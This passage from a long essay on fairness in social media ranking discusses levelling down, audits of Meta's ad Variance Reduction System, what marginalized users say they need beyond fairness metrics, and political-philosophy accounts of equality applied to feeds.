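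A trade-off measured before a policy starts may not last. Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a bank judged on accuracy can get better results because its applicants become more likely to default, since people who are almost certain to default are easy to classify. A rise in accuracy after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the intervention helped anyone.

In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2020), Lily Hu and Yiling Chen showed that a stricter parity requirement can leave both groups worse off. The algorithm looks for the most accurate rule that keeps the gap between groups within a limit, but accuracy doesn't measure how many people get what they need. If a rule accepts 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of another, the most accurate rule with no gap could accept 25 percent of each.

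### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a related problem called levelling down, in which a system becomes "fair" by getting worse for the group it served better. Engineers can close a performance gap by improving the system for the disadvantaged group or by degrading it for the advantaged one. A metric that measures only the gap improves equally either way, and degrading a system is usually easier.

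Suppose a hostility classifier wrongly pushes down 10 percent of group A's harmless posts and 4 percent of group B's. To close the gap, the engineers could collect better examples of how A's members write, or they could push down another 6 percent of B's harmless posts at random. The second option would make the two rates equal without improving the violation score of any of A's posts.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such a loss can rarely be justified, especially in medicine, where missing more cancers in one group does not help another. They think the field has adopted a strict form of egalitarianism by default because gaps are easier to measure than welfare. They instead propose minimum rate constraints, which require a system to reach an acceptable level of performance for every group. For downranking, one such rule might be that no community has more than 5 percent of its harmless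 posts pushed down. Making results worse for B would not help a platform meet this rule. But a platform could meet it by pushing down almost nothing, so it would also need to catch a minimum share of hostile posts.

The objection to levelling down is weaker for a feed than for cancer screening in one respect. Space at the top of a feed is limited, so equalizing exposure always takes visibility from someone. When B's posts drop, others rise, and some of those may be A's. But this defence fails if the two communities mostly have different readers, and it doesn't apply to accuracy, because misjudging more of B's posts makes the feed worse without improving the system's accuracy on A's.

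Evidence on how often levelling down happens is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that earlier studies found it in image and language tasks. But when they tested eight methods of reducing bias on 44 tasks with data in tables, such as predicting income or credit risk, disadvantaged groups gained and advantaged groups lost. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions rose by a large amount in 37.5 to 84.4 percent of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 31.3 to 62.5 percent. When the researchers applied the best method only to disadvantaged groups, those groups gained without a loss to the others, and overall performance stayed about the same.

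That is encouraging for lending, but a hostility score works on language, so the earlier, less favourable results may be the better guide. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) warns of a "race to the bottom" and tests methods against the stricter standard of reducing gaps without making any group's results worse. Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also identifies cases where rules meant to increase fairness make certain subgroups significantly worse off.

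### What fairness interventions have achieved

Some efforts to reduce bias have helped. Baumann describes a widely used American algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their past care as a measure of need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' need and favoured white patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem in 2019, then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 84 percent.

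The researchers found the fault by comparing groups, but they corrected it by changing what the algorithm predicted rather than by adding a rule that forced the two groups' numbers to match. For a societal objective, the equivalent would be to revise the codebook, for example by no longer counting emotion as a sign of support for violence.

The largest intervention on a social media platform followed a 2022 lawsuit in which the United States alleged that Meta's algorithms discriminated in choosing which Facebook users saw housing ads. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The department announced in 2023 that a court would oversee compliance until June 27, 2026.

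VRS compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. "Variance" here means half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's expected and actual share of impressions, or views. If men and women are each expected to get 50 percent but men get 40 and women 60, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Ads compete for each slot in an auction, and VRS raises or lowers an ad's bid to move the actual shares closer to the expected ones. Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes, and the system that adjusts the bids doesn't receive any individual's race or gender.

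Timmaraju and colleagues, who work at Meta, report a two-week test on the live platform. The better of two versions reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10 percent by 76 percent for gender and 54 percent for race. That is a large improvement on the chosen metric, and Meta went on to use the system for all housing ads in the United States.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, audited VRS from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, one with VRS and one without, each with a budget of $20. In all 18 pairs that tested variance by race, it exceeded 10 percent without VRS and was below 10 percent with it. The researchers couldn't see Meta's target shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS ads. This makes VRS look somewhat better on this measure, but the change was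 still large and consistent.

However, VRS reduced the average number of people who saw the ads by 9.8 percent and raised the cost of reaching them by 12 percent. Imana and colleagues broke the results down by group for a hair product ad that Facebook would otherwise show mostly to Black women. In four of six tests, both groups being compared saw the ad less often with VRS, which is levelling down on a real platform. The tests were small and used ads for other products labelled as housing ads, so the figures for actual housing ads may differ.

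The settlement's way of counting also leaves gaps. It counts impressions instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. It also counts every ad equally, however many people see it. For race, Meta may exceed the 10 percent variance limit on up to 19 percent of the larger ads. In a sample of almost 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of impressions. Imana and colleagues claim only that the rules would allow Meta to exploit these gaps, not that it does.

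The drop in reach also seemed unnecessary. Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget equally between four separate campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This nearly always reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person.

Dividing a budget this way requires knowing which group each person belongs to. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studies people whom a platform can't classify, using a state government's real ad campaign on Google Search. The ads offered help to people starting businesses, and Google had been showing them disproportionately to men. Google labels users as male, female or unknown. People without a label are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so a campaign aimed only at labelled men and women could leave these groups out. VRS also ignores impressions to people of unknown gender when it calculates variance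 by gender. Corpus and Koenecke gave unknown users a share of the budget, which reduced the gender skew and cost less than targeting only by gender.

### Metrics as diagnostics

Many of these problems arise because people treat a metric as a target. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* holds that metrics are "at best diagnostics" and should never be constraints for a system to satisfy. On this view, a gap in false positive rates is like a fever. It is a reason to look for a cause, and lowering the number directly could hide the illness. The correction of the health algorithm fits this approach well.

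The defence answers much of the criticism. The conflict between metrics matters less if nobody has to satisfy them all, since an auditor can use several and ask why they differ. Developers also have little reason to make a system worse for the better-served group to improve a number that carries no reward. And a diagnostic doesn't need to capture everything a marginalized community cares about, as long as it finds some real problems.

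But a diagnostic can miss a problem. An auditor who checked only political posts would find nothing wrong with the ranking in the counting example. The defence therefore works only if auditors try several denominators and keep looking even when the numbers match.

It also assumes that someone will act on the diagnosis. Narayanan counts VRS among the few partial successes, and adds that none would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal pressure. Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under those labels, its variance by race stayed above 10 percent, about as high as without VRS. The test covered only one ad, but it suggests the binding target made a difference.

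A target may therefore be worth having if it comes with a safeguard against the easiest way of meeting it. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead of impressions and requiring that an ad's total impressions don't fall. For downranking, a platform could limit both the gap in false positive rates and the share of each community's posts that are wrongly downranked. In the counting example, a 2 percent limit on that share would allow A's 0.9 percent and rule out B's 3.6 percent.

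## What marginalized users need that fairness metrics leave out

A platform could keep both the gap in false positive rates and the share of wrongly downranked posts within limits and still fail some users. When researchers ask marginalized people about algorithms, many of their complaints are about things neither number measures, such as harassment or having nobody to appeal to.

### What people objected to

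In the summer of 2016, a team largely from Google asked 44 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area about algorithmic fairness (Woodruff, Fox and colleagues, *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, 2018). The participants were Black, Hispanic or mixed race, or had low incomes and no college degree. In five-hour workshops, they discussed three cases: a news site that showed a man ads for better-paid jobs than a woman, search suggestions that linked Black men and children with crime, and a restaurant app that left out neighbourhoods with high crime rates.

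Most participants had never heard of algorithmic unfairness, but it reminded them of things that had happened to them offline. They described police stops, shop staff who followed them around, and people who stereotyped them as angry because they were Black. They were most upset by how search results and feeds portrayed people like them. One participant pointed out that a search for "two Black teenagers" returned mugshots, while a search for white teenagers showed them playing basketball. Several worried about what their children would find.

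Small statistical differences between groups troubled the participants much less, and most considered such differences natural and impossible to fix. "I don't expect perfection, of course," one said. But a small gap can do a lot of damage in total. If a system wrongly pushes down 5 percent of one community's harmless posts and 4 percent of everyone else's, a member who writes 200 harmless posts has ten pushed down instead of eight and probably won't notice. Over a million harmless posts from that community, the gap means an extra 10,000 are pushed down. Small gaps are therefore still worth measuring, though the participants' responses suggest that closing them would not address their main complaint.

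Participants also disliked personalization based on group traits. "They're just basing it on what they think I am," one said. This complicates fairness interventions such as Meta's, which rely on guesses about users' race. The participants might have accepted guesses meant to protect them, but the researchers don't report asking.

Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. The sample was small and local, the workshops took place at a Google site, and the facilitators introduced the topic as "algorithmic discrimination", which may have primed people to think of racism. The study also had no comparison group of more privileged users. Still, participants rarely mentioned unequal accuracy across groups, the problem fairness researchers have spent much of their effort on. They more often blamed unrepresentative programmers, prejudiced users and the news media. Most expected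 companies to act whatever the cause, although a few thought free speech left companies little room to do so.

### Safety and visibility

Later research on particular groups identifies needs that barely came up in the workshops. According to *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025), which summarizes earlier studies, transgender and non-binary users feel they have little control over whether TikTok shows them content that maligns them. Hostile users also falsely report queer videos as inappropriate to train the recommendation algorithm against them.

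Transfeminine users in this research knew that a boost from the algorithm could bring them both opportunities and attacks, so exposure is a poor measure of how well a feed serves them. They had worked out ways to limit the risk, and the researcher Michael DeVito calls these methods "algorithmic trapdoors". For example, a creator's followers might view her videos 10,000 times a month and leave one abusive reply per 1,000 views. If the platform then corrects a shortfall in her exposure by adding 10,000 views from strangers, who leave ten abusive replies per 1,000, her exposure doubles and the abuse rises from 10 replies to 110. Some creators would accept that for the larger audience and others wouldn't, so they need a say in who sees their posts.

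Protection from abuse also depends on who decides what counts as abuse. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) combines ratings from 16,221 Americans with a simulation, and concludes that unrepresentative pools of raters leave groups unequally protected from what they themselves find toxic. The mechanism is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. If 80 percent of a group's members consider a certain kind of post abusive, but only 30 percent of other people do, and the group supplies a tenth of the raters, the share of raters who object is

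0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%

A platform that follows the majority leaves the posts alone. If the group supplied half the raters, the share would be 55 percent and the platform would act. An auditor who takes the majority's labels as the truth would find no mistake in either case, so equal true positive rates would not reveal the group's complaint.

Disabled users face a version of both problems. *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025) cites a study of blind TikTok users titled "I Got Flagged for Supposed Bullying", a quote from a user who had been replying to someone who harassed them about their disability. A hostility score could repeat this mistake if it rated an angry reply without the message that provoked it. Users can sometimes protect themselves by blocking or reporting people, but only if they can operate the controls. The 2025 paper examines how accessible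 such tools are on Facebook and X.

### Appeal

In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants assessed a hypothetical model that removes sexually explicit images from social media. They expected it to flag queer bodies regardless of context and to break up online spaces where young queer people find company they lack offline. They also objected that creators often can't find out what triggered a removal or contest it. Error rates don't measure whether creators can do either. Four people discussing a scenario can't establish how common these problems are.

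Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, explains that equal error rates can have unequal consequences because people with more money and time are more likely to be able to contest a wrong decision. Suppose a platform wrongly pushes down 100 harmless posts in each of two communities, and an audit finds no disparity. Members of the better-off community appeal 60 of these decisions, members of the other appeal 20, and reviewers restore 80 percent of the appealed posts. The better-off community gets 48 posts back and the other gets 16, leaving 52 and 84 mistakes uncorrected.

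An auditor could catch this by measuring errors again after appeals. Downranking usually leaves no appeals to measure, though, because authors rarely know that a platform has pushed their posts down. They would first need a notice that explains the decision well enough for them to dispute it.

An appeal can also conflict with privacy. If a system misreads a reclaimed slur, the author's most convincing defence may be that they belong to the group the slur targets. A closeted gay user would then have to choose between accepting the mistake and telling a company that he is gay.

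### Groups that a platform cannot count

An auditor who compares groups needs to know who belongs to each, and for some groups that information is missing. Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, give several reasons why this happens with sexual orientation and gender identity. Some data collectors don't think to ask, while others would endanger people by asking or face legal limits on what they may record. These identities can also change over time and may not fit fixed categories.

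The danger is greatest outside countries with strong legal protections. In some countries that criminalize homosexuality, the authorities have used social media and dating apps to find and entrap queer people. A platform that recorded its users' sexual orientation to check for bias would create the list such authorities want. Similarly, a researcher could use a tool that recognizes queer content to show that a platform suppresses queer posts, but a censor could use the same tool to find more posts to suppress. Tomasev and colleagues describe protecting privacy and exposing censorship as a duality, since the first means stopping anyone from inferring identities and the second means showing whose speech is missing.

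Asking users to volunteer their identity avoids some of the danger but can give the wrong answer. In the example below, 1,000 queer users and 9,000 others each write the same number of harmless posts, and 200 of the queer users tell the platform they are queer. The other 800 use more coded language, which the model misreads more often.

| Users | Number | Harmless posts wrongly pushed down |
|---|---|---|
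| Queer, disclosed | 200 | 5% |
| Queer, not disclosed | 800 | 15% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 5% |

The true rate is 13 percent for queer users and 5 percent for everyone else. But the platform can only compare the 200 volunteers, at 5 percent, with the remaining 9,800 users, who average 5.8 percent, so it would conclude that queer users do slightly better than others. The error could also go the other way if people who are open about their identity attract more false reports.

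Researchers face the same selection problem. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) used 23 interviews and eight focus groups with disabled people to explore moderation that users can adjust to their own needs. All participants had disclosed their disability on social media. That suited a study of hate aimed at people because of a known disability, but people who keep a disability private may want different things.

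A platform could instead guess who belongs to a group from what people post or follow. Tomasev and colleagues warn that such proxies can build stereotypes into the measurement. A guess can also out someone, even if nobody meant to publish it. In 2017, Stanford researchers trained a model to guess sexual orientation from photos of faces. Critics have found serious flaws in the work, but a reliable model would be more dangerous.

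Some methods, such as distributionally robust optimization, try to protect groups without identifying them. Engineers train the model to perform as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. This suits groups that need to stay hidden, but a strong guarantee is hard to achieve. If a system wrongly pushes down 2 percent of all harmless posts, a group that writes 5 percent of the harmless posts could have up to 40 percent of its own pushed down, because 0.05 × 40% = 2%. To guarantee that no group of that size has a rate above 5 percent, engineers would have to cut the overall rate to 0.25 percent. The posts that a model handles worst may also come from people who write sarcastically or spell badly, so much of the improvement may go to users who aren't marginalized.

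Safety and privacy can conflict even when the platform has good data. Deadnaming, or calling a transgender person by the name they used before transition, is a common form of abuse. A system can recognize it more reliably if it knows the old name, but the person often wants to keep that name private. Tomasev and colleagues conclude that queer people should help develop such systems.

### Three limits of antidiscrimination thinking

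Suppose a platform did have complete and safe data. Hoffmann argues that fairness research would still inherit three weaknesses from American antidiscrimination law.

One problem is the search for bad actors. In 1978, the legal scholar Alan Freeman argued that the US Supreme Court had come to treat discrimination as the misconduct of particular people, so that victims had to trace a specific harm to a blameworthy person. Hoffmann thinks researchers have replaced the bad actor with bad data or a bad algorithm and ignored the wider causes.

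Harm in a ranked feed may have no single cause. For example, a group of users might falsely report a transgender creator's videos. The model then learns from the reports, and the engagement score falls because fewer people see the next video. Testing the model on sample posts would detect at most one part of this. Looking for specific faults is still useful, because an engineer can stop training the model on unverified reports without waiting for prejudice against transgender people to end.

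Courts tend to consider one kind of disadvantage at a time. Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that Black women lost employment discrimination cases partly because courts compared them with Black men when they alleged racism and with white women when they alleged sexism. A fairness audit can fail in the same way if it checks race and gender separately.

| Authors | Harmless posts | Wrongly pushed down | Rate |
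|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |
| Black men | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| White women | 10,000 | 850 | 8.5% |
| White men | 10,000 | 950 | 9.5% |

The rate is 9 percent for Black authors, white authors, women and men. An auditor who checks race and gender separately will find no disparity, even though Black women lose posts at more than three times the rate of Black men.

The obvious remedy is to check combinations, and some methods do this for very large numbers of subgroups. Hoffmann regards them as an improvement but thinks they miss Crenshaw's larger point about how institutions create and rank such categories. She also objects that audits concentrate on who is disadvantaged and ignore who benefits. For a hostility score, this would mean asking why calm and formal writing became the standard, as well as who falls short of it. That is a good question, but the table shows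 that a more careful count would already help Black women on this platform. Checking every combination is difficult, though, because ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 subgroups, many of them too small to measure.

Hoffmann's last criticism is that antidiscrimination law focuses on a narrow list of goods: rights, opportunities and resources. Reach fits this list well because a platform can count it and give a community more of it, but dignity does not. Her example is Safiya Noble's account of the degrading results Google once returned for "black girls". A company can compensate people for lost money, but she argues that compensation feels inadequate after an attack on their dignity. Participants in the Google workshops reacted similarly to demeaning portrayals.

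In a feed, this means that a community's members could have as much reach as everyone else while most of the posts about them at the top of other people's feeds are insults. A platform could measure some of this by asking users how posts portray their group. But someone would have to decide which portrayals are demeaning and which are fair criticism, and members of the group may disagree. Hoffmann presents these limits as a starting point for further fairness research.

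### Wrongs that a comparison cannot show

Most fairness metrics compare groups, so they can't detect a wrong that a system does to everybody equally. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), give the example of a judge who denies parole to every defendant without considering the facts of any case. All the defendants get the same treatment, and all can complain that the judge ignored their rights. Similarly, if a platform pushed down every harmless account of police violence, the false positive rate for such posts would be 100 percent in every community, with no gap between them.

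Metrics that measure only gaps between groups fail in this example. The platform would violate a limit on the false positive rate itself, like the minimum standards that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose. Such a limit wouldn't detect every non-comparative wrong, because a person can be entitled to an explanation even if the decision was right.

Fazelpour and Lipton trace the problem to a method that political philosophers call ideal theory. Its followers describe a perfectly just world, measure how far the real world departs from it, and try to close the gap. Fairness researchers do this on a small scale when they assume that groups would have equal rates in a fair world and adjust a model until the rates match. The method doesn't explain why the rates differ, so the adjustment may fail to help the people it should.

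In one example from computer science graduate admissions, researchers trained a model that had to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender. It favoured applicants in subfields that attract more women, such as human-computer interaction, so women who applied in machine learning, where they were scarcer, did worse. A platform that didn't know its users' gender could make the same mistake by boosting topics that women often write about. Women who write about car repair would lose reach, even though women's average reach would rise.

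Metrics also don't determine who should correct a disparity. Narayanan recalls that in 2016, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and the service covered less than half as large a share of Black residents as of white residents. How much of the history behind that gap Amazon should correct is a political question. Responsibility seems somewhat easier to assign for a feed. A platform is responsible for how heavily it penalizes a protester's anger, though not for the law that provoked it.

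### Fairness as a property of institutions

Narayanan goes further, arguing that calling an algorithm fair or unfair is a category error because fairness belongs to the whole decision-making system, including the organization, its staff and the ways people can challenge decisions. For example, even if COMPAS's error rates had been equal for Black and white defendants, people could still object to jailing someone for a crime they might commit.

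Narayanan's main example is automated hiring. Some employers make applicants record video interviews or play games, which software then scores. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether the scores predict how well people do the job. Journalists found that one product gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. He thinks applicants are harmed even if every group gets equal scores, because they have to perform for a machine that may be measuring nothing. Employers use such tools mostly for low-paid work, and an auditor who examines one tool at a time will miss this inequality.

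A hostility score can also satisfy fairness metrics without being valid. A system that pushed down a tenth of all posts at random would have the same true and false positive rates in every community, but it would be useless. An audit that finds equal rates therefore doesn't show that a score measures hostility, or that emotion deserves a penalty.

Narayanan particularly emphasizes appeal and explanation. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the scandal led the government to resign in 2021. He argues that such systems have often relied on flawed data and given people no chance to appeal. Companies and governments have been more willing to fix statistical gaps than to provide appeals, because appeals require staff and automation was supposed to reduce staffing. For example, if a platform flags a million posts a day, authors appeal 1 percent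 of the decisions, and each review takes five minutes, the platform needs about 104 people working eight-hour days.

Adding people to the process helps only if they can use their judgement. Viana Ferguson, a former Facebook moderator, came across a photo of a white family with a Black child and a caption about a home needing a pet. She thought the post was plainly racist but couldn't persuade her manager to remove it, because no rule covered an insult that depended on the image and caption together. Narayanan would like software that explains its decisions, handles simple appeals and passes unusual cases to a person. In August 2025 he thought such software was not close, but language models have improved quickly since then, so his estimate may be out of date.

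### Before and after the score

Other critics draw on a distinction in legal theory between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision. Substantive equality also accounts for how people came to be in different positions and what happens to them after the decision. In college admissions, a formal approach applies one standard to all applicants, while a substantive approach would try to reduce the differences in schooling that produce unequal grades and to make a good life depend less on getting into college.

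For a ranked feed, a platform could act before the score by stopping the harassment that provokes angry replies, or after it by reducing the penalty for a high score. In the earlier example, equal accuracy led a system to push down 20 harmless posts in community A and 60 in community B. If each post would have had 100 readers and the penalty removes 90 of them, A loses 1,800 readings and B loses 5,400. If the penalty is capped at 20 readers per post, the losses fall to 400 and 1,200. The cap leaves both communities' false positive rates unchanged but shrinks the gap in lost readings from 3,600 to 800.

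The cap also lets hostile posts keep more of their readers, which reduces the score's intended benefit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much reach the penalty must remove before readers feel any warmer toward the other party. The field experiment on X tested only a severe penalty, so it doesn't show how much is needed.

### What defenders of metrics can reply

Many of these criticisms depend on knowledge that metrics provided. No user can compare her reach with a whole community's, and the people in the Google workshops thought small disparities were harmless. Narayanan accepts that bias in a central automated system is fairly easy to quantify, and that quantifying it drew new attention to old inequalities. He lists some resulting changes, including Amazon scrapping a gender-biased résumé screener. British police also changed a risk assessment tool over concerns that it disproportionately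 flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods.

A number also gives a court something to enforce. A judge can check whether Meta has kept the variance of its housing ads below 10 percent but would struggle to check whether it has treated people with respect. However, a court could equally enforce requirements that aren't fairness metrics, such as a deadline for answering appeals or a duty to notify authors.

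Critics sometimes argue that small fixes make deeper reform less likely. Narayanan calls fairness in hiring software "a bandage for a bandage", since the software distracts from a broken hiring process, but he concedes that the effect on reform is hard to test. A test would have to compare similar institutions with and without the fix over years. The available evidence is about publicity. Fazelpour and Lipton cite a hiring company that used a single metric to advertise its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". This shows that companies can misuse a metric, but not that the metric prevented reform. Fazelpour and Lipton still consider many metrics useful as diagnostics.

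The defenders' best point may be that structural critics seldom say what a ranking engineer should do. Hoffmann recommends attending to the social orders that algorithms help create, which gives little guidance to someone who has to set λ. Narayanan is sympathetic to structural criticism but thinks it has engaged too little with technical detail and has mostly been limited to blunt questions, such as whether to build a system at all.

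Some of the needs users describe can still become engineering requirements, and a platform can meet several of them without knowing anyone's identity. It can tell every author when it pushes a post down, and let creators limit how far their posts spread beyond their followers. It can also count abusive replies per author. Before a trial of a new ranking, it could identify the tenth of authors who receive the most abuse, randomly assign them to the old or new feed, and compare how much abuse each group gets afterwards. Raters would still have to agree on what counts as abuse, but the platform could learn whether the new ranking increases abuse of its most harassed authors without collecting data about their identities.

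## What political philosophy says a fairness standard must settle

A platform that can't fix every problem at once has to decide which losses matter most, and to whom. Political philosophers debated such choices long before engineers did. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, one of the works on which Jia and colleagues based their warning, Binns (2018) applies the philosophers' arguments to automated decisions. He concludes that "fairness" in machine learning is best understood as a placeholder for several different ideas about equality. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) is more critical, finding that most technical proposals rest on a naive understanding of the philosophers they draw on.

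### What should be equal

Egalitarians believe that people should be equal in some respect, but they disagree about which. Binns lists four candidates. The last column of the table suggests what each would mean for a feed.

| What should be equal | What it means | What a platform could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Pleasure, or getting what one wants | How satisfied each community is with its feed |
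| Resources | Income, assets and similar means | How many readers each community's posts reach |
| Capabilities | The ability and the means to do certain things | Whether members can organize a meeting or find help |
| Standing | Equal political and democratic status | Whether members can object to a decision as easily as others |

John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin defend versions of equality of resources, Amartya Sen defends equality of capabilities, and Elizabeth Anderson defends equality in social relations. Suppose blind users' posts reach as many people as everyone else's, but the reply button doesn't work with screen readers. Blind users then have equal resources but unequal capabilities, because they can't join the conversations their own posts start. They might still say they are satisfied if years of bad software have taught them to expect little, which is a common objection to using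 welfare as the measure of fairness.

Binns notes that decisions about loans and insurance mostly distribute resources, while blocking someone from an online discussion may have more to do with welfare or capabilities. A fairness metric borrowed from lending may therefore measure the wrong thing when applied to a social media feed.

### When groups value the same outcome differently

Most work on fair machine learning also assumes that all groups value a given outcome alike. Binns thinks this assumption may be safe for loans and jobs, since most people who apply for them want them. But he warns that it may fail for recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, because their many possible outcomes have no agreed order from best to worst.

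The benefit of a new ranking to a group g is

benefit to g = Σ (change in an outcome) × (value of that outcome to g)

and most metrics use the same values for every group. Suppose a new ranking gives each post 30 more readings by strangers and 10 fewer by friends. An auditor who counts readings finds a gain of 20 per post in every community. Comedians who give every reading a value of 1 do gain 20. But members of a bereavement group might value a friend's reading at 3 and a stranger's at 0, so each of their posts loses 30.

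This may be the most useful point in Binns's paper for thinking about feeds, though he makes it in a few sentences and gives no evidence of how often groups differ in this way. The example of the transfeminine TikTok users who found ways to limit the risks of a boost from the algorithm suggests that he is right. It also suggests that members of one group can disagree about how large an audience they want, which complicates his point.

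### Different rules for different parts of life

Michael Walzer argues that social life has separate "spheres of justice", each with its own standard of fairness. In Binns's example, an employer may test applicants and hire the best, but a state may not test voters, because the right to vote shouldn't depend on talent or effort. Equal opportunity may therefore suit economic decisions, while civic decisions may call for equal outcomes. At an airport, for example, social solidarity might require that guards search no group more than others, even if base rates differ.

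Feeds already have one rule of this kind, since Meta's settlement set binding targets for housing ads only. Ordinary posts are harder to sort by topic. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, argues that people will eventually use every medium of public communication to discuss politics, so nobody can neatly separate political talk from the rest. For example, a football forum may spend a week on a player's protest. Posts about football, jobs and elections also compete for the same few places at the top of a feed.

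The comparison with voting is also limited because a state can give everyone one vote, while a platform can't make readers give every post equal attention. Walzer's idea therefore works better for narrow rules, such as one requiring that every community be equally likely to see information about how to vote.

### Choice and luck

Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from free choices and informed gambles, but want to correct those that result from sheer luck. Binns applies this to COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts that took account of crime in a defendant's family, social circle and neighbourhood. Critics usually object that such facts correlate with race, but a luck egalitarian would object even if they didn't, because people don't choose their relatives.

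On this view, a score is unfair if it penalizes a dialect learned in childhood, but not if it penalizes a deliberate insult. Many cases fall in between, such as that of the campaigners in the earlier example, who chose to write about a voting law but didn't choose the law itself.

Anderson objects that luck egalitarianism abandons people whose choices help others. Someone who gives up a paid job to care for a dependent relative has chosen to be poorer, so the theory offers them nothing. Jens Damgaard Thaysen and Andreas Albertsen reply with a narrower version, in which people should answer for creating advantages and disadvantages but not for how they distribute existing ones. A carer takes on a burden that somebody had to bear, so this version doesn't hold them responsible for the resulting disadvantage. Likewise, a volunteer might collect and repost abusive messages so that other users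 can report the senders. A hostility score would rank her posts lower, and she could avoid this by stopping, but the abuse would still be there.

To apply either version to individual authors, a platform would have to know why each one posted. Binns acknowledges that this information is usually missing from the data, and collecting it would be intrusive. Luck egalitarianism is more practical when a designer checks the codebook and asks whether a rule penalizes something authors can't easily change.

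### How a gap came about

Some egalitarians object to all inequality. Others object only to inequality that came about in the wrong way, a view Derek Parfit called deontic egalitarianism. Suppose posts in Welsh have fewer readers than posts in English. A deontic egalitarian has no complaint if the only reason is that fewer people know Welsh, but the complaint is much stronger if fewer people know it because schools punished children for speaking it.

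This matters when groups have different base rates. Binns cites Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who argues that the crime statistics used to defend racial profiling may partly reflect what the white majority does or fails to do, so the majority can't treat them as plain facts when it justifies the policy.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of conflicting metrics. There, B's higher base rate left it with a false positive rate of 8.6 percent, against 2.2 percent for A. Now suppose that 200 of B's 300 hostile posts were replies to abuse that the platform itself had recommended. Without the abuse, B would have written 800 posts instead of 1,000, 100 of them hostile, for a base rate of 12.5 percent. With the same true positive rate and the same precision, B's false positive rate would be

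0.125/0.875 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 2.9%

Most of the gap would disappear without any change to the scoring model. An engineer who treated B's base rate as fixed would never consider this remedy.

Binns concedes that the history of a gap may not settle which metric to use. People also disagree about history: supporters of each American party can give an account in which the other side started the hostility, and a platform that adopted either account would be taking sides. A platform is best able to establish its own history, such as which posts it recommended to whom.

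### Recognition

Recognition means being treated as a person or culture of equal standing, which is different from getting an equal share of goods. Binns, citing Charles Taylor, gives the example of a state with several official languages, which may have a duty to represent them equally even if nobody can show that unequal representation leaves individual speakers worse off. Similarly, a platform in a bilingual country might show all users posts in their own language but draw its national trending topics only from the larger language. Speakers of the smaller language might lose few readers but could reasonably object that the platform treats only the other language as the nation's.

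Philosophers disagree about whether recognition is a separate part of justice. Nancy Fraser holds that justice requires both recognition and fair distribution, and that neither reduces to the other. Axel Honneth holds that disputes over wealth and resources are fundamentally about whose traits and contributions a society values.

If a codebook penalizes emotion, authors from a community with a heated style of argument lose readers, and they may also conclude that the platform regards their way of talking as inferior. For Fraser, these could be two separate wrongs, and giving the authors their readers back would remedy only one. For Honneth, the loss of readers is itself a form of disrespect, so the platform has to change what it values. Both views give a reason to revise the codebook, so an engineer may not need to settle the dispute.

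Binns suggests two technical responses: representing groups equally in a ranking, and giving due weight to different outlooks in a classifier that enforces norms. He explored the second in his study of men's and women's toxicity ratings.

### Applying Rawls to a feed

Binns leaves most of these questions open. Other philosophers have tried to answer them, often starting from Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their position in it. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) applies the resulting principles to AI. One of them, the difference principle, allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

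The difference principle is a demanding standard. Suppose the worst-off users rate their experience of a feed at 40 out of 100, and one new design would raise this to 42 while another would raise it to 46. Both designs would help these users, but the principle requires the second, even if most other users would be happier with the first.

It is unclear whether the principle applies to feeds. Rawls meant it for the "basic structure" of society, such as the constitution and the economy, and called it a macro principle, not a micro one. Gabriel identifies two grounds for applying principles of distributive justice to a practice: it maintains fair conditions in society over time, or it profoundly affects people's lives. He argues that AI systems used in criminal justice, welfare and credit now qualify on both grounds. Recommender systems probably qualify on the second, since they influence what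 people believe and want, but he is unsure about the first and calls the attempt to extend the principles "somewhat inconclusive".
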